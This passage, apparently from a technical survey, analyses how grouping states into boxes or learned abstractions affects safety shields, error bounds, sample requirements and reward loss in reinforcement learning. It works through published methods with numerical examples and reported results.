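where η is the largest difference between the true transition probabilities and those the learned model permits. H limits the expected number of steps until the outcome is decided, and κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement in the learned model. With η = 0.01, H = 2 and κ = 0.028, the extra term is 0.42, and the bound allows a loss of more than 80% of B. With η = 0.0001 it drops to 0.007. The reward guarantee therefore needs far more data than the safety guarantee, which holds even with wide limits if a shield exists at all.

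Both reward bounds also assume that the sequence of abstract states and actions determines the exact concrete states. In Pacman it does, because the path so far shows which coins are left. The assumption fails for a robot moving randomly through boxes, because many positions fit the same sequence of boxes. Suppose driving on is safe from the far side of a box but not from the near side. A policy that uses the exact position could drive on only from the far side, while a shield that is given only the box may have to forbid driving on from anywhere in it. Widening the limits can make a shield sound for boxes, but these theorems then no longer bound the loss of reward.

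### The same error in both uses

Guided practice tolerates an inaccurate model much better than a shield does. The robot described earlier fell only once in ten visits to the edge, which lowered its computed maximum risk to 0.05, exactly the limit.

During guided practice, this error wastes time. No part of the model has a risk above λ, so the optimiser finds no counterexample for the robot to practise on. The robot goes back to exploring, and more visits to the edge will usually correct the estimate. It falls a few more times in the meantime, and the method does not guarantee to prevent these falls.

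A shield built on the same estimate would let the robot drive fast every time. The true risk would be 0.1, twice the limit the shield is supposed to guarantee, and the error would become apparent only after repeated falls.

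## How box size and tolerance affect accuracy and learning speed

More visits would eventually correct the estimate behind that faulty shield. With narrower boxes, the model distorts the environment less, but each box gets fewer visits.

The model has to converge to a correct map of danger and the agent to a good policy, and these can happen at different speeds. An agent may find a safe route past a pit long before the model correctly maps its far side. It may also have an accurate map and still need thousands of runs to find the best route.

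Ji and Filieri's agent learns from its exact state and uses the boxes only to choose which transitions to replay. Box size can affect how fast their agent learns, but the final policy may still treat two positions in the same box differently. Lavaei and colleagues' agent sees only which box it is in, so box size also limits how good its final policy can be.

### Error from the width of the boxes

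Lavaei and colleagues bound this limit for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. A policy's probability of success in the grid model differs from its probability of success in the real system by at most

T · δ · H · V

where δ is the largest distance between two states in the same box, H measures how quickly the transition probabilities change with position, and V is the volume of the region that the task allows. The grid model treats every state in a box like one representative point. This causes an error of at most δ · H · V in each step, and the errors of all the steps add up.

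For a linear system with normally distributed noise, H is the sum of

2|aᵢⱼ| / (σᵢ · √(2π))

over all pairs of coordinates. Here aᵢⱼ is the effect of coordinate j on the next value of coordinate i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in coordinate i. This H already adds up the changes over all next states, and the errors that Lavaei and colleagues report match T · δ · H without the factor V. Halving the noise doubles H, so the boxes must be half as wide. Without noise the bound fails altogether, because two neighbouring states then lead to two different points with certainty.

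In one example, a heater has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees for ten steps. A temperature difference shrinks to at most 97.8% of its size in each step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.316 degrees, so H is about 2.47. For an error of at most 0.05, the boxes can be 0.05 / (10 · 2.47) ≈ 0.002 degrees wide, so it takes about 990 boxes to cover the two-degree range.

With n such rooms, H is n times as large. The distance δ is now the diagonal of a box, so each side can be only δ/√n long:

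| Rooms | Largest δ (degrees) | Box width (degrees) | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 990 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.00072 | 7.8 million |
| 4 | 0.00051 | 0.00025 | 3.9 · 10¹⁵ |

If the rooms exchange no heat, an engineer can analyse each one separately and avoid the large grids. This doesn't work for a system like the cart-pole, whose four coordinates influence one another.

The bound applies to a single policy used in both the grid model and the real system. The best achievable probabilities in the two can differ by up to twice the bound. Keeping that difference below 0.05 requires boxes half as wide, and therefore 16 times as many in four dimensions.

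The bound is very conservative in this example. When Lavaei and colleagues widened the boxes from 0.01 to 0.2 degrees, the bound rose from 0.25 to 4.9, although no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. The best success probability in the grid model barely changed, from 0.9753 to 0.9743, so ten boxes would probably have been enough for this room. The bound is calculated as if every step caused the largest possible error in the same direction, but in practice errors on the two sides of a box's centre partly cancel.

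### Adding the error from merging

If the program then merges boxes into groups that meet the ε-bisimulation condition, this adds an error of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, the horizon bound for ε. For small ε, this is about T · ε, so the total error is at most about

T · (δ · H + ε)

Both errors grow with the number of steps, so the larger of δ · H and ε dominates at any horizon where the approximation holds.

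With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, merging alone can add an error of 0.096 over ten steps, nearly twice the target of 0.05, however narrow the boxes are. In the heated room, box width adds more error than this tolerance only when the boxes are wider than about 0.004 degrees, so a grid of 0.002 degrees wastes much of its precision. Splitting the permitted error evenly between box width and tolerance would give boxes 0.001 degrees wide and a tolerance of 0.0025.

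Merging saves little in this room because the transition probabilities change at nearly the same rate everywhere, so the engineer could do about as well by using wider boxes from the start. Merging saves more when only some regions need narrow boxes. Bounds of this kind don't cover Ji and Filieri's merging rule.

### Why finer boxes need more data

The grid bound assumes exact transition probabilities. An agent that estimates them from a fixed number of visits has to spread those visits over all the boxes.

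Take the strip of floor where the chance of falling declines evenly from 0.35 on one side to 0.05 on the other. Suppose the agent visits it 1,000 times, spread evenly, and the model cuts it into k boxes of equal width. Within a box, the true chance of falling varies over a range of 0.3/k, which gives a typical grouping error of 0.3 / (k · √12). Each box gets 1,000/k visits, so the sampling error grows with √k. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

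| Boxes | Visits per box | Grouping error | Sampling error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Five boxes give the best result, and fifty are no better than one. With one box, the estimate for the dangerous side is always too low, however much data the agent collects. With fifty, the estimates scatter around the right values and improve with more data.

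The best number of boxes grows with the cube root of the number of visits, and the combined error shrinks at the same rate, so a thousand times as much data makes the estimate only ten times as accurate. With a million visits, the best number is about 46 boxes, and the combined error is about 0.003. A tenfold improvement takes about 10,000 times as much data in two dimensions and a million times as much in four, if the probabilities vary along every axis and the visits are spread evenly.

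A model for a safety proof also has to cover the worst position in each box. If the engineer knows how fast the chance of falling changes with position, the program can add 0.15/k to each estimate to cover differences in position and two standard errors to cover sampling error. Five boxes are again about the best choice, but the upper limit for each box is then typically 0.087 above its estimate. With the risk limits in the earlier examples, a margin of that size could affect whether a policy passes.

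### How quickly the map of danger becomes accurate

Ji and Filieri's boxes can generalise from a few accidents, because one box can enclose many of them. Suppose a pit is rectangular and the agent's falls are spread evenly over it. The smallest box around m falls covers, on average, a share of

((m − 1) / (m + 1))ⁿ

of a pit in n dimensions. Covering 90% takes 38 falls in two dimensions and 76 in four. A uniform grid that learns the label of each box separately is much slower. If it has ten intervals along each side of the pit, it needs about 230 falls in two dimensions and 23,000 in four.

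The advantage is smaller for a diagonal or curved pit, because the agent has to fall in enough times to locate the sides of several boxes. An agent that always approaches from the same direction also learns little about the far side of the pit.

For a general set of boxes, Ji and Filieri derive a sample bound from a 1989 theorem by Blumer and colleagues. If the cover consists of s boxes, the share of misclassified states is at most u with probability at least 1 − q once the number of samples reaches the larger of

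(4/u) · log(2/q)

and

(16 · v · s · log(3s) / u) · log(13/u)

Here v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a single box, the largest number of points that boxes can separate in every possible way. It is 4 for rectangles in a plane and 2n for boxes in n dimensions.

For 30 boxes in a plane, with u and q both at 0.05, the first expression gives only a few hundred samples. With base-2 logarithms, the second gives

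16 · 4 · 30 · 6.49 · 8.02 / 0.05 ≈ 2.0 million

Ji and Filieri don't state the base of the logarithms, and natural logarithms would give 0.96 million samples. The failure probability q has little effect on the number of samples required, because it appears only in the first expression, which stays below 2,000 even when q is one in a million. The permitted error u has a much larger effect. Lowering it to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 13 million samples with base-2 logarithms.

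The theorem assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution, but an agent's successive positions depend on one another, and the places it visits change as it learns. Ji and Filieri address this by using a lower bound on the probability of visiting any reachable state. The bound is above zero as long as the agent keeps exploring, but it can be tiny. For example, if an agent picks one of four actions at random 10% of the time, and a state can be reached only by ten particular moves in a row that the agent never makes otherwise, the probability of reaching that state is (0.1/4)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶ per run.

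The theorem also requires the boxes to classify every sample correctly. Ji and Filieri let their boxes cover a fraction f of the visited safe states, and the minimum side length d can force the boxes to cover some, so the bound doesn't strictly apply. They say such bounds are usually far higher than practical cases need, and use them mainly to argue that the map converges at all.

### Sensitivity to d, f and ε

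With a larger minimum box side d, one fall marks more of a pit but can also mark safe ground. In the Mars rover environment, d = 0.01 is much smaller than the moves, which can be up to about 10 units, so one fall marks almost nothing beyond the spot where it happened.

The fraction f can also leave safe states inside unsafe boxes. The method minimizes the number of boxes, so it uses up this allowance whenever that saves a box. If f stays at 5%, the share of safe states that the model labels unsafe may stay near 5% however much data the agent collects, so lowering d alone wouldn't make the map exact.

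Ji and Filieri tested several values of f and ε in the frozen lake and Mars rover environments. A lower f left fewer safe states inside the unsafe boxes, and a smaller ε merged fewer boxes. They allowed f = 15% and ε = 0.05 for the Mars rover, perhaps because boxes can't match its unsafe regions exactly.

These tests concern the map, and the learning tests in the previous section didn't vary d, f or ε, so neither set shows whether a finer map leads to fewer accidents. The number of abstract states alone doesn't predict how long a finer map takes to compute. The optimiser took about three times as long per counterexample for the hybrid grid as for the frozen lake, although the hybrid grid had fewer abstract states.

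### What grouping can cost in reward

If an agent has to act on groups instead of exact states, it may lose reward even with unlimited data. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) bound this loss in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. Suppose that for every action, the best achievable future reward differs by at most Δ between states in the same group. The best policy for the grouped model then loses at most

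2Δ / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the original MDP. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the value of each group depends on the values of other groups, so an error of Δ can grow to Δ/(1 − γ). These errors can make the agent choose an action that is worse by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). It can make such a choice at every step, which adds the other factor.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 10, and Δ = 0.01 reduces it by at most 2. With γ = 0.99 and the same Δ, the total is at most 100 but the bound on the loss is 200, so the bound gives no information about the loss.

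ε measures a difference in probability, not in reward as Δ does. A similar bound holds for ε if the states in each group earn the same rewards and meet the ε-bisimulation condition. For rewards between 0 and 1, comparing the original and grouped models step by step shows that the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.8 out of a maximum possible return of 10. Ji and Filieri's agent doesn't have this loss, because it acts on its exact state.

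*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy-dependent lower bound on reward in the original model. The bound equals the policy's reward in the abstract model minus a penalty divided by 1 − γ, where the penalty reflects the mismatch between the two models. The paper's algorithm adjusts both the policy and the grouping to raise this bound, so it doesn't rely on the worst case over all policies.

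### Q-learning when the agent sees only boxes

Q-learning on a grid needs no transition probabilities. With 990 boxes and the heater's ten settings, the agent stores 9,900 values for each time step, while a full transition model for the room has nearly ten million entries. Lavaei and colleagues state that if the learning algorithm converges on the grid model, the resulting policy's success probability is within 2 · T · δ · H · V of the highest possible.

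Their argument applies convergence theorems for finite MDPs to an agent in a continuous environment, but the sequence of boxes that the agent sees generally isn't Markov. A 1995 result by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan partly resolves this problem. If the agent explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, Q-learning on grouped states converges to the solution of the MDP defined by the average transition probabilities in each group. These averages are about as close to the probabilities at each position as those of a representative point are, so the grid bound still holds. If the agent changes how it explores as it learns, the averages change too, and this argument no longer guarantees convergence.

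Lavaei and colleagues tested Q-learning on the heated room and on a road with a traffic light, where the agent has to keep the number of vehicles below 20 for ten steps. In the table, "best" is the highest success probability in the grid model, calculated from the known dynamics. "Learned" is the agent's own estimate of its success probability after a million runs:

| Box width | Room, error bound | Room, best | Room, learned | Road, error bound | Road, best | Road, learned |
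|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.9753 | 0.9698 | 0.016 | 0.9995 | 0.9856 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.9753 | 0.9745 | 0.032 | 0.9995 | 0.9975 |
| 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.9753 | 0.9543 | 0.080 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 |
| 0.1 | 2.47 | 0.9754 | 0.9779 | 0.160 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 0.2 | 4.94 | 0.9743 | 0.9732 | 0.319 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |

In the road environment, the narrowest boxes give the best guarantee but the worst learned result. A width of 0.01 means 2,000 boxes, so with two traffic-light settings and ten time steps, the agent has to learn 40,000 values. A million runs update each value about 250 times on average, compared with about 5,000 times when the boxes are 0.2 wide.

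The results for the room show no clear pattern. In three cases, the learned estimate exceeds the best possible probability, so the estimates contain errors. They don't measure how often the learned policies succeed, and the table can't show which policy is safest. Lavaei and colleagues also compared the room's policies after 100,000 and eight million runs, and found that the policies got closer to the best policy with more training.

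### When finer boxes learn better

By contrast, Jin and colleagues found that finer boxes gave higher average rewards for the mountain car and the cart-pole. They trained controllers for these and two other tasks, ten times for each of three box sizes. For the pendulum, widths of 0.001 and 0.01 worked about equally well. The fourth task, a platoon of four cars, gave less clear results because a large penalty for collisions made the rewards fluctuate.

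The difference from the road example is probably due to how the agents store what they learn. In tabular Q-learning, each box has its own values, and visiting one box doesn't update the values of its neighbours. Jin and colleagues feed the limits of the box into a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one box to similar ones. Their agent therefore needs much less extra data when a box is split. This doesn't reduce the work of a model checker that has to examine the boxes one by one.

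The cart-pole results also show that the box widths need not be equal. With a width of 0.01 for all four coordinates, the controller earned much less reward than one trained without boxes. Reducing the width to 0.001 for the pole's angle alone raised the reward to nearly the same level as without boxes.

Jin and colleagues then checked whether the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within a given angle of upright. They trained a separate controller for each grid and stopped the search at a million abstract states:

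| Width of position, velocity, angle, angular velocity | Angle limit 0.209 | Angle limit 0.22 | States examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | fails | fails | 450,000 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | fails | passes | 510,000 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | fails | passes | 350,000 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | undecided | undecided | 1,000,000 |

Because the check is sound, a pass holds for the real system under the known dynamics, but a failure may be a false alarm. A finer grid can turn a failure into a pass, but the finest grid has so many states that the search ended without an answer. Refinement can also make checking faster. At an angle limit of 0.22, the third grid passes after 350,000 states and 456 seconds, compared with 510,000 states and 793 seconds for the second, possibly because narrower boxes include fewer transitions that the real system can't make, so the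 search reaches fewer boxes. The controllers also differ, which may explain part of the change.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of abstract states more systematically, in MDPs with 100 concrete states. Their abstract states are weighted mixtures of concrete states instead of boxes, and their algorithms use the exact transition probabilities, so the results contain no sampling error. They first determined how many abstract states they needed to meet their condition for an exact match. With that many, the policy converged to the best one in every task. With 80%, 50% or 20% as many, the policy often failed to converge and its reward oscillated.

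Exact matching can be too strict to reduce the number of states. In Zhao and colleagues' larger version of a four-room maze, it requires as many abstract states as concrete ones. The algorithm that maximises the lower bound can use fewer. With 5,000 concrete and 500 abstract states, their formula for the number of operations implies about a tenth of those needed to evaluate a policy exactly. In the smaller tests, the actual reward rose along with the lower bound, but it sometimes oscillated in these tests too. Zhao and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the penalty, which becomes very large when γ is close to 1.

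### Starting coarse and refining

The best box size changes during training because the agent has little data at first and much more later. The agent can therefore start with a few wide boxes and split them as it learns.

On the strip of floor, cutting a box in half gives two boxes whose average chances of falling are 0.275 and 0.125. The difference of 0.15 exceeds two standard errors once each half has about 55 visits, so splitting makes sense after about 110 visits in all. Each further halving takes about eight times as many visits, because the differences are half as large and twice as many boxes share the data. Ortner's (2013) method uses this kind of statistical uncertainty to decide when to refine.

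Jin and colleagues suggest a simpler procedure in which one trains with coarse boxes and refines them until the reward matches that of a controller trained without boxes. This requires training the controller without boxes too. Because the procedure adapts the grid to the reward, the grid may still be too coarse to prove safety, as the first row of the cart-pole table shows.

Rosas refines the model based on how well the agent has solved the current abstract problem. The bound from the first section is the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, and further practice reduces only the learning error. Once the learning error is about as small as the abstraction error, more practice on the same model can at best halve the bound, so the agent should switch to a finer model.

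Solving a coarse model first can save computation. Suppose γ is 0.9, the learning error starts at 10, and each round of value iteration reduces it by 10%. Solving a fine model until the learning error is 0.1 takes 44 rounds. If the agent starts with a coarse model whose abstraction error is 0.5, it needs 29 rounds to bring the learning error below 0.5. After it transfers its values to the fine model, the learning error is at most the sum of the coarse model's learning and abstraction errors, just under 1, so 22 more rounds are enough. If the coarse model has a hundredth as many states, its 29 rounds take less computation than one round on the fine model, and the total computation falls by about half.

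Rosas's abstractions are soft, which means that a concrete state can belong to several abstract states with different probabilities. The method also groups actions. For example, "pick up the passenger" in a taxi task matters only where a passenger is waiting. To build an abstraction, an optimiser minimises

(information kept about states) + λ · (information kept about actions) + β · (distortion)

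Here λ is a weight, not a risk limit. Distortion measures how much the grouped state-action pairs differ in their rewards and transitions. A larger β produces a finer abstraction, so the method raises β whenever the learning error is small enough. The use of information to measure compression comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far data can be compressed at a given loss of accuracy.

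Rosas tested the method on three standard problems. The table shows the effective number of abstract state-action pairs as a share of the original number, at the first point where the policy earned the best possible reward. For comparison, it also shows exact bisimulation and an exact method that can match different actions in different states:

| Problem | Original pairs | Exact bisimulation | Exact, with action matching | Adaptive method |
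|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| Key and door | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation merges nothing in any of these problems, while the adaptive method finds an optimal policy with at most a third of the pairs. This works because an abstraction can get the rewards somewhat wrong without changing which action is best. The method mostly merges states in the four-room maze and actions in the taxi problem. The taxi problem also needs a relatively fine abstraction before the policy becomes good, so its coarse stages contribute less.

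In another test, the agent restarts failed computers in a ring of N machines, which has 2ᴺ states. As N grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the information to earn 99% of the full reward. The abstractions mostly tracked local groups of failures, such as how many neighbouring machines were down, instead of the ring's exact state.

These problems are all small and finite, and the agent plans with a model instead of learning from experience, so the results show how far the method can compress a problem but not how many accidents or training runs it would save. Rosas leaves model-free learning, where the agent would have to estimate both errors from samples, to future work. For safety, the rule would also need a different measure of error, because a shield that compares risk with a limit needs accurate risk estimates. An abstraction can lead to the best actions even when its estimates of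 their risk are wrong.

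## Learning the grouping with neural networks

Boxes work best with a few meaningful coordinates, which a robot that sees through a camera doesn't have. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 coordinates, so cutting each one in half already gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes. Two pictures of the same ledge in different light would also fall into different boxes. Instead, a program can learn which states belong together.

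### Compressing the behaviour of a trained policy

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a policy that an agent has already learned. They run it in an environment with unknown dynamics and record what happens. They then train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each state and a decoder network reconstructs it. The encoder turns each state into a string of bits, and all states with the same string form one abstract state.

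During the same training, other networks learn the abstract model's transition probabilities and rewards, and a "distilled" policy that chooses actions using only the bits. If the original actions are continuous, the networks also learn a small set of abstract actions. The output is a finite MDP that a model checker can analyze and a policy that runs in both this MDP and the real environment.

Training minimises the sum of two loss terms, distortion and rate. Distortion is high if the networks reconstruct the recorded states, actions and rewards badly. Rate is high if the abstract model and the distilled policy predict the encoded behaviour badly. Some of the bits store the state's label, which comes from a known labelling function, so an abstract state never mixes safe and unsafe states. Ji and Filieri's agent, by contrast, has to discover the unsafe states by entering them.

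The encoder can make the rate very low by giving every state the same bits, which makes the next abstract state trivial to predict. In a cart-pole test that replayed recorded transitions uniformly, only two abstract states remained in use. To counter this, Delgrange and colleagues ignore the rate at first, reward the encoder for using many bit strings, and replay transitions from rarely used abstract states more often.

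### What the two losses guarantee

Two losses measure how well the abstract model matches the environment:

Lᵣ = average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

Lₚ = average of D(s, a)

R is the real reward and R̄ is the model's reward. D(s, a) is the largest difference, over all sets of abstract states, between the real probability of moving into the set and the model's probability. If D(s, a) is at most ε in every state, Lₚ is also at most ε. But Lₚ can be at most ε even when D(s, a) is larger in some states, because both losses are averages over the states and actions that occur while the distilled policy acts in the real environment.

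Averaged in the same way, the difference between the real discounted risk and the model's is at most

γ · Lₚ / (1 − γ)

and the difference in expected reward is at most

(Lᵣ + γ · K · Lₚ) / (1 − γ)

where K is no larger than the model's highest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ. The bounds assume that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, which is the case if every run ends with a restart.

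Discounted risk weights an accident after t steps by γᵗ. If the robot on loose ground falls with probability 0.001 at each step, it is certain to fall eventually, but its discounted risk at γ = 0.99 is only 0.09. A low discounted risk therefore doesn't show that the robot meets a limit λ on its risk of ever falling.

To estimate Lᵣ, the program runs the distilled policy and averages the differences between real and predicted rewards. Estimating Lₚ directly would require many next states from the same concrete state, which an agent can't collect without a simulator that it can reset. Delgrange and colleagues therefore average

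1 − P̄(φ(s), a, φ(s′))

over the recorded steps, where P̄ is the model's transition probability and s′ is the state that actually followed. The long-run average of this quantity is never below Lₚ, so it is safe to use in the bound. Both estimates are within u of their long-run averages with probability at least 1 − q after

ln(4/q) / (2u²)

steps. With u = 0.01 and q = 0.005, this is about 33,400 steps. Like the Clopper–Pearson formula, this assumes independent samples, which the steps of one run usually aren't. The bound on risk also magnifies any error in the loss. With γ = 0.99, estimating that bound to within 0.01 takes about 330 million steps.

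In a random environment, the estimate stays high even if the model is perfect. At the edge of the ledge, a model with the exact transition probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has no transition loss, but the estimate converges to

1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62

More data can't reduce this figure, because it reflects the environment's own randomness.

### States that the policy rarely visits

An average can hide a large error in a rare state. If the distilled policy spends one step in a thousand beside a pit, and the model's predictions there are completely wrong, this adds at most 0.001 to Lₚ. Yet the model may classify a deadly position as safe.

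Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in discounted risk between two concrete states s and t in the same abstract state:

γ · Lₚ / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t))

Here ξ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in s. With γ = 0.9 and Lₚ = 0.001, the first factor is only 0.009. But if the policy spends one step in 10,000 in each state, the bound is 180, which is too large to limit the risk. Even the initial state, which the safety requirement is about, can be rarely visited. If runs last 200 steps on average, the policy spends only 1/200 of its time there, so the error at the start can be 200 times the average error.

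The tests covered five standard control tasks: cart-pole, mountain car, acrobot, pendulum and lunar lander. The abstract models ranged from 9 bits (512 possible states) and two actions to 16 bits (65,536 possible states) and five actions. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The reward loss was low, but the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 for most of the trained models.

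With γ = 0.99, a transition loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8 on a difference that can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.83, and a discount that low gives little weight to anything more than a dozen steps ahead. The true losses may be much lower than the estimates, but the certificate has to be computed from the estimates. The experiments show that the method can simplify a policy without losing reward, but they don't certify that the policy is safe.

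### Follow-up work on learned models

The autoencoder's training objective only approximates the two losses, so reducing it doesn't guarantee a better abstract model. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) puts these losses directly into the objective. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Additional networks estimate this distance by learning to tell real behaviour from the model's. The new method distils policies up to ten times faster and no longer needs the special measures against collapse.

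The group also ran a model checker on the resulting models. Slides by Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, *Distillation of RL Policies through Bisimilar Latent Models with Formal Guarantees*, list failure values between 0 and about 0.07 for the five tasks. Failure can mean, for instance, that a run ends before the agent reaches its goal. These values describe the abstract models, and the losses determine how far the values in the real environments may differ. The slides also present a 2024 extension to partially observable environments, but it requires access to the full state during training.

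Improving a policy with a learned model is also difficult because the new policy may visit states that the old one avoided. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a model that wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every action has a negative reward. The old policy almost never visited that region, so the error barely affected the losses, but the policy that is optimal in the model goes straight there.

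The grouping itself can also become wrong. In another of their examples, the agent reaches state 2 with probability 1 − p and state 3 with probability p. Under the current policy, the two states have almost the same value, so the encoder merges them. But a rarely used action gives a reward of 2 in state 2 and −2/p in state 3. With p = 0.1, an agent that always takes this action in the merged state receives an average reward of 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 20 = −0.2, which is worse than under the current policy.

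Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit each policy update. The new probability of every action must stay between 2 − C and C times the old one, where C is between 1 and 2. For finite environments, they prove that suitable updates within these limits never make the policy worse and eventually lead to the best one. They also show that improvements in a learned model carry over to the real environment if the model's losses are small enough. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods. "Safe" here means that the expected reward doesn't drop much, so the guarantee doesn't limit the risk of an accident. The problem in the earlier examples could also arise with a shield, since blocking actions changes which states the agent visits.

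### Proposing a partition and searching for a violation

*Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) also learns a grouping from samples, but accepts it only after proving it correct for every state. It uses decision trees instead of neural networks because a solver can check trees more easily. The input is a deterministic system with a known transition function and labels. The theory allows infinitely many states, and the implementation handles states made up of integers.

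A decision tree assigns each state to a class. Its top nodes test the labels, so states with different labels never share a class. The method also learns the next class for each class, and a formula that computes a whole number, here called a counter, from each state. The result is valid if two conditions hold for every class c whose next class d is different from c:

- Every state in c moves either directly into d or to another state in c with a lower counter.
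- No state in c moves to any class other than c or d.

A counter can't fall below zero, so the system must eventually leave c and enter d. If a class is its own next class, the system never leaves it.

The program finds such a partition in a loop:

1. The learner chooses the tree's tests, the next classes and the counters so that the conditions hold for a finite set of sample states.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
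3. If it finds one, it adds this state to the samples and the learner tries again. If there is none, the partition is a proved bisimulation.

If no choice fits the samples, the program adds another layer to the tree. Both the learner and the verifier use an SMT solver, which checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The verifier can therefore handle infinitely many states without listing them. If no tree of this kind describes a valid finite partition, the loop may never finish.

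One example is a program that takes two integers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The method sorts all pairs of integers into three classes: equal numbers, unequal positive numbers, and all other pairs. The sum of the two numbers can serve as the counter for the second class. Starting from 21 and 6, it falls from 27 to 21, 15, 9 and 6, when both numbers are 3. Pairs in the third class never become equal, so the program runs forever on them.

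Abate and colleagues tested the method on two protocols that synchronise clocks. Verification took between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds on average. In the largest safe version of one protocol, with 250 million states, the method took 1.6 seconds to check both that the clocks stay close together and that they keep agreeing on the same time. The faster of two methods in the model checker nuXmv took 193 seconds for the first property and didn't finish the second within 500 seconds. With only 250 states, the established tools were about as fast or faster. The advantage at large sizes depends on the system having a small quotient.

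Like the branching version in the section on tolerances, the bisimulation ignores how long the system stays in a class, so it doesn't suit requirements with a step limit. The method also doesn't handle randomness. If a robot can slip, a class may have several possible next classes, and the verifier would also have to compare the probabilities of reaching them.

### Training networks to reproduce a distance

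Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced bisimulation metrics for MDPs in 2004. Instead of sorting states into groups, a metric gives each pair of states a distance, which is 0 if they are bisimilar. The original metric considers the worst case over all actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used 2020 version by Pablo Castro that follows a single policy:

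d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W(s, t)

Here r(s) is the average reward for the policy's next action in s. W(s, t) is the average distance d between the next states of two robots that start in s and t, when their random moves are linked to make this average as small as possible. Because d appears on both sides of the equation, a program can find it by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the equation repeatedly until the distances settle.

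In states u and v from the section on tolerances, the robot falls with probability 0.10 and 0.12 respectively, and otherwise reaches the goal. If only the goal earns a reward, which is 1, and the run ends there or in the pit, the distance between goal and pit is 1. Under the best linking, the two robots end in different places with probability 0.02, so with γ = 0.9 the distance between u and v is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Their expected discounted rewards are 0.81 and 0.792, which also differ by 0.018. In general, the distance is an upper limit on this difference.

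A neural network can learn such distances by encoding each state as a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists approximates d. Each training step takes two recorded transitions and computes the right-hand side of the equation from their rewards and encoded next states. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this target and the distance between the two current states' encodings. The policy learns from the same encodings, which make it easier to ignore details such as the background of an image.

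A recording contains only one next state for each transition, so the program can't find the best linking. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) samples the next states from a learned model and treats them as independent. As a result, two robots in the example that both start in u end up in different places with probability 0.18. The computed distance is 0.162 instead of 0 from u to itself and 0.176 instead of 0.018 from u to v, so most of the measured distance comes from chance.

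Zhang and colleagues identify two defects in the 2020 equation. One is that it compares average rewards. Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 1 in one state, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in another, and a third action earns nothing in either. If the policy chooses the rewarding action half the time in both states, the average rewards are equal and the distance can be 0, although the policy must act differently in the two states. They instead compare the rewards for every pair of actions and average the differences, which gives 1/2. But comparing either state with itself also gives 1/2, so the new measure partly reflects the policy's randomness.

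The other defect is that the balance between immediate and later differences stays fixed throughout training, although the best balance may vary between tasks and over time. Zhang and colleagues make the balance adjustable and prove that the distances still converge if it settles or changes slowly. They report better policies on standard robot-control benchmarks.

### Learning a bisimulation without a distance

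*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids using distances. Its method, VIBES, encodes the history of camera images and actions into an abstract state. It trains one network to predict the next abstract state from the current one and the action, and a competing network to predict it from the full history. If the competing network predicts better, the encoder has lost useful information. The objective penalises this difference in performance and also encourages the encoder to keep the information needed to predict rewards.

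Freed and colleagues prove that the best solution is a bisimulation if some encoder can make both predictions as well as the full history allows and the training data covers all histories and actions. They point out that their own encoder adds random noise, so it can't meet the first condition exactly. They don't bound how much reward the agent can lose because of the remaining error.

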